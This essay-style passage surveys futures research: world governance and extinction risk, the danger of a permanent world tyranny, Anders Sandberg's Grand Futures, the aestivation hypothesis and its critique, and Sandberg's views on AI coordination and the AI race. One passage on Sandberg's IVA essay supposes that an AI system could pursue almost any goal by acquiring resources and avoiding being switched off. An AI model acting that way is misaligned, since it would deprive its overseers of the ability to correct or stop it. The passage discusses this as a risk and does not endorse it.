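Jebari and Adler answer that world governance would mainly change the situation in which leaders act, and only secondarily how much they care. This is a good reply, since leaders in the Cold War had every reason to want their own countries to survive and still built arsenals that could destroy them. But it shows only that incentives are the wrong measure, not how much world governance would reduce existential risk, which Jebari and Adler admit is hard to predict. Arrhenius was bolder in the 2024 report, where he credited the centre with findings on how global governance could "radically" reduce existential risk.

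The table extends the earlier illustration. In every row the risk is 1/6 in each of the first two centuries.

| Risk per century after that | Expected further centuries | Centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6, no fall | 5 | 1 |
| 1/12, half as high | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1/120, a twentieth | 84 | 17 |
| 0.1 percent | 695 | 139 |
| 0.1 percent for ten centuries, then 1/6 again | 12 | 2.4 |

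Halving the risk makes little difference. To reach 0.1 percent, governance would have to eliminate more than 99 percent of the risk, including most of the risk from accidents and from technologies nobody has invented yet. Jebari and Adler do not claim governance could do this alone. They think it would give humanity time to find other ways to reduce the risk. This is plausible, but it means the hypothesis also depends on those other ways.

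The final row shows that the reduction must also last. Jebari and Adler reply that several of their theorists expect world governance to be stable. Wendt thinks so because everyone would have secure recognition, and Fukuyama because democracies would have no reason to arm against each other. Deudney's arrangement would be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor. That condition is a problem for longtermists, since the enormous futures they describe usually have people living on many worlds.

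The authors conclude that their argument gives reason to think the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, are more likely to be survivable, though it may not support expecting a future of a billion years. Preventing extinction now would then be worth more than if the risk stayed constant, but a few safe millennia would not give it astronomical value.

### The danger of a lasting tyranny

Jebari and Adler write about extinction and do not discuss what would happen if a world state became a tyranny. People can survive under a tyrant, but a permanent world tyranny would destroy much of humanity's potential, which makes it an existential risk. World governance could therefore lower extinction risk and still raise existential risk. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good.

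Their argument depends on the world state being stable, but that stability makes this danger worse. People can flee a national dictatorship, and foreign powers can weaken or defeat it, but under a world state there would be nowhere to flee and no foreign powers. In the example with 695 expected centuries, nearly all come after the risk has fallen. If the world state that lowered the risk had a one-in-five chance of being a permanent tyranny from the start, about 139 of those centuries would, in expectation, pass under tyranny, as many as removing this century's risk would add.

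Wendt's theory suggests one answer, that people whom a tyrant denies recognition will keep fighting until they get it. This assumes that repression remains difficult, and better surveillance could make it easy. Deudney's answer is more convincing because his arrangement divides control of the most dangerous weapons so that no single authority can seize them all. The worst case is probably the one in Jebari and Adler's reply to Mearsheimer, where a future great power has the military reach to dominate the whole world. Jebari and Adler take no position on which form world governance will take, because they consider the forms quite similar in their effect on extinction risk. The forms differ much more in how easily one ruler could take control of everything.

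## Anders Sandberg's work on the far future and AI

Anders Sandberg began his main work on the far future at Oxford and has continued it in Stockholm, where he has also written and spoken about AI. His largest project is *Grand Futures*, a book about what a civilization could achieve within the laws of physics.

### Grand Futures

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice based on effective altruism, that he decided to write the book in November 2016, during a hailstorm on a Dutch beach. He wanted to combine his research on many scattered subjects into one hopeful picture. The book covers how rich a surviving civilization could become, how far it could spread, how much energy it could collect and how much it could compute. Sandberg waits until late in the book to discuss which of these things would be good.

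Sandberg was still at Oxford at the time of the interview, and the draft ran to 1,400 pages. Friends had already persuaded him to drop the first third, on how to solve the world's present problems. He gave a talk called "The Path to Grand Futures" in 2024, according to the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes new technologies. The book still appears to be unpublished. The Institute for Futures Studies did not announce it in any of the ten news items it posted between 25 May and 19 November 2026, and Sandberg's biography for a Barcelona lecture on 9 December, Deep Dive's *What's Next for Humanity?*, does not mention it.

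Nobody knows what people will want in a million years, so Sandberg looks for limits that hold whatever they want. This approach, called exploratory engineering, is one of the topics of Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). One such limit concerns the speed of spacecraft. Scientists know how strongly atoms can bind, so they can calculate how hard an impact any shield of ordinary matter could take. At 1 percent of the speed of light, a one-milligram dust grain carries enough energy to break all the bonds in about 75 grams of diamond, and at 90 percent it carries enough for about two tonnes. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from Sandberg's book.) A fast spacecraft would therefore need luck, heavy shielding or many copies of itself, and Sandberg expects small robots to make the journey rather than people.

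Much more modest futures are also physically possible. Sandberg once calculated that solar panels on part of the Sahara could power emulations of every human mind indefinitely. He doubts that humanity would stay that way, because someone would eventually want to explore space.

Society may set tighter limits than physics. Moving a galaxy could take a billion years, but few organisations last more than a few centuries. Sandberg fitted curves to data on how long past civilizations survived, and published the result as a separate book chapter. The best fit was exponential decay, which means an old civilization is no more likely to collapse in the next century than a young one. He concludes that collapse is mostly bad luck rather than growing decadence, and that the best protection is to have several civilizations, so that the survivors can resettle the space of any that fail.

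Such backups can be very beneficial. If civilizations had a half-life of 500 years (a made-up figure), each would have a 13 percent chance of collapsing in a given century. The chance of ten all collapsing in the same century would be about one in 760 million, but only if their collapses were independent. A war among them, or a dangerous technology they all adopted, could destroy them together.

### The aestivation hypothesis

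Physics also limits computation. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, his FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković used this limit to propose an answer to the Fermi question of why nobody has seen any aliens. They suggested that advanced civilizations spread early, secured their resources, and are now aestivating, as animals do when they sleep through a hot summer, while they wait for the universe to cool.

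Their argument starts from a result called Landauer's principle. Erasing a random bit of computer memory reduces the disorder, or entropy, of the memory, so entropy somewhere else has to rise by at least as much. If the computer gets rid of it as heat, in surroundings at temperature *T*, the erasure costs at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer can in principle avoid most of this cost by working reversibly, so that it never discards information. It still has to erase bits to correct errors, however, and a civilization with a finite store of energy can pay for only a finite number of erasures.

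The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvin, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, the universe will cool to about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. It will stay above absolute zero because an expanding universe like ours has a horizon that gives off very faint radiation at that temperature.

| When | Temperature | Minimum cost of erasing a bit | Erasures per joule |
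|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |
| In 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| In 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

Dividing the last figure by the first gives a gain of about 10³⁰. With that gain, converting the Earth's mass to energy at the end of the wait would power about a hundred times as many erasures as converting the mass of the observable universe would today.

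In practice the gain would be smaller. At the final temperature, a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and his co-authors thought it more realistic to run the computer at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which reduces the gain to a factor of about 300 million. Even that computer would need 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years to use up its energy, far longer than matter will last if protons decay after roughly 10³⁴ years.

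The hypothesis also requires that some alien civilizations matured long before ours, expanded, learned to coordinate, and kept control of their territory. At least some of them must also aestivate almost invisibly. This last assumption makes the hypothesis partly testable, because sleeping civilizations would want to prevent natural processes from wasting their resources. If they cared about ordinary matter, for example, they might stop very heavy stars from forming, since these collapse into black holes, and astronomers would notice the shortage.

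### Why waiting may gain nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett (one of the founders of the physics of computation), Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel accept Landauer's principle but deny that it gives a reason to wait. Erasing information takes less energy in a colder universe only if a civilization has to release its entropy into the background radiation, and at present it has plenty of other places to put it.

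Take two identical blocks, each of which needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. One is at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. An engine running on the difference can power a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder block, until both are at 250 kelvin. The number of bits it can erase is

(*S*max − *S*) / (*k* ln 2)

where *S* is the blocks' entropy at the start and *S*max is the most they can hold with the same energy. Here that gives about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of the universe does not appear in the formula, so a civilization could do this today or in a trillion years with the same result. The scarce resource is the gap between *S* and *S*max, known as negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of memory at any time.

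A civilization would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all such differences. The only difference left would then be between its own lukewarm matter and the cooling background, and it could erase the most bits by letting the background get as cold as possible. Bennett and his co-authors argue that it could put off even this stage by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated containers and using it as a new store.

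In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that computers waste less negentropy when they run slowly. That gives aliens a reason to compute slowly but start as soon as possible. In any case, they would need to stay alert to defend themselves.

Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarised the argument fairly, but this does not mean he accepted their objection. He and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. They had already allowed in their original paper that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used to erase information, but they presumed that making one would take work unless a civilization found it ready-made. Bennett and his co-authors answer that the universe is full of ready-made ones. This is a convincing objection to aestivation as an explanation of why the sky looks empty today, though it leaves open that waiting could bring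 a large gain in the very distant future.

Sandberg now seems to rely less on the idea. He told 80,000 Hours that he was rather fond of an explanation by Hanson, one of the critics, in which expanding civilizations exist but have not reached us yet.

### Would people still need to be free?

Sandberg and his co-authors treated each alien civilization as a single agent that had solved its coordination problems. Among humans, coordination on that scale could take away people's freedom. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a single system in control might stop humanity from destroying itself, but that systems which force everyone to do the same thing are "terrifyingly dangerous".

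He returns to this conflict in a talk recorded by the Foresight Institute. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg starts from the idea that institutions make up for the limits of human minds. A queue settles who goes first without an argument, and a market coordinates millions of people who know very little about each other. Both depend on people acting for themselves. Proponents of extended cognition hold that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking. Sandberg argues that anyone who accepts this should accept that software, particularly AI, can extend thinking too.

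AI could make it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate agreements and enforce them, and it could do the thinking that companies and governments now need humans for. Sandberg concludes that individual autonomy may become unnecessary for material welfare, and so optional. He argues that policy should aim to gain the benefits of much better coordination while preserving "a liveable niche for humanity".

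It is debatable how far freedom depends on being economically useful. Retired people in democracies keep their rights after they stop working, which suggests that law and morality can protect freedom without an economic reason. But retirees live among workers and voters who expect to grow old themselves. If hardly anyone's work or cooperation were needed, people would have less power to resist a government that took their rights away.

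AI could also weaken the state instead of making society better coordinated. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence could make the state despotic through better surveillance, or irrelevant by empowering private groups. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions in which humans keep meaningful oversight, and regulation that can adapt. Their proposals are more specific than Sandberg's aim, and the second danger shows that protecting people from the state would not be enough.

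The recording is undated and lists no co-author. It comes first in the Foresight Institute's list of Sandberg's talks, above a 2025 talk called "AI & Leviathan". The list seems to run from newest to oldest, so the recording is probably from late 2025 or 2026. It mentions neither IFFS nor the Mimir Center.

### Taking AI leaders at their word

On 16 November 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) published Sandberg's essay *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future") in a series on Sweden's future as a technological nation. In it, he urges Swedish decision-makers to take the warnings of AI company leaders seriously and to plan for a radically different world. He thinks politicians and financiers are so used to hidden motives that they cannot believe these leaders mean what they say. He writes that Washington and Beijing are starting to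 take notice, but Brussels has not yet done so.

His main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, but few people took it seriously while AI could barely program. AI can now complete whole software projects. Sandberg cites Anthropic's figures that AI led 1 percent of the company's research projects in January 2026 and 26 percent in August. He also cites a report by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before. He expects the method to scale well because companies can start new AI researchers in the cloud cheaply and at once.

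The danger is that humans would quickly lose the ability to outwit AI. An AI system could have almost any goal, and acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve whatever goal it had. Sandberg thinks most goals, pursued far enough, would be very harmful to humanity. Like Jebari and Adler, he warns that competitors who believe they must win the race have a strong motive to neglect safety. He adds that AI is dangerous even without superintelligence, because it already helps terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states.

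In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) reports that the people building AI fear that progress will soon accelerate violently, and asks whether to believe them. AI leaders are sincere, but they could still be wrong. One reason for doubt is that the parts of research AI does not speed up can limit the pace of the whole project. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the team works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant programming would only double its speed.

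Sandberg recognises part of this problem and warns that more code does not necessarily mean more progress. The METR figure is better evidence because it concerns how fast the models improve, and it shows that the acceleration has begun. Whether it becomes an explosion depends on whether AI can also take over the slower parts of research, such as choosing experiments, and whether there is enough computing power to run those experiments.

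Describing the situation as a race is also problematic. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. For example, speeding up might raise a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, but also raise its chance of losing control of the AI from 10 to 50 percent. Its chance of being first with an AI it controls would then fall from 45 to 40 percent. This doesn't undermine Sandberg's argument about motives, which requires only that the competitors believe they have to win. But if Grace is right, correcting that belief would be as important as preparing for the outcome of the race.

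### Optimism about AI

Two months before the essay, Sandberg had sounded more cheerful. In *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026), an episode of the Swedish computer security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden recorded on 10 September and published three days later, the host introduces him as someone who thinks the problems of AI are solvable and the future is full of potential. Both the podcast's introduction and the biography for the Barcelona lecture give his affiliation as the Institute for Futures Studies, without mentioning the Mimir Center.

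Sandberg begins with the images people use to think about AI. He draws on Fred Polak, a Dutch futures researcher who argued in the 1950s that every society reasons about the future through familiar images. For AI, the usual image is the robot skeleton from the *Terminator* films, which Sandberg considers a poor description of the risk. If Polak was right, policymakers who picture a killer robot may overlook software that has no body.

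The mathematician Olle Häggström, one of Sandberg's co-authors on a 2019 paper about humanity's long-term prospects, is much less hopeful. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström (2026) calls AI the greatest risk of the rest of the 2020s. Someone can agree with Sandberg that the problems are solvable but doubt that companies rushing to develop AI will solve them in time.

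Sandberg's work on the far future partly supports Häggström. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity would not necessarily lose much value if superintelligence were impossible, because self-replicating robots about as intelligent as animals could already mine asteroids and build on an enormous scale. Other galaxy clusters will also stay within reach for a few hundred billion years, and a century spent making AI safe would be less than a billionth of that. The delay would do more harm to people alive today, since some of them would die of diseases that better AI might have cured. It could also do long-term harm if another catastrophe, which advanced AI could have prevented, struck in the meantime.
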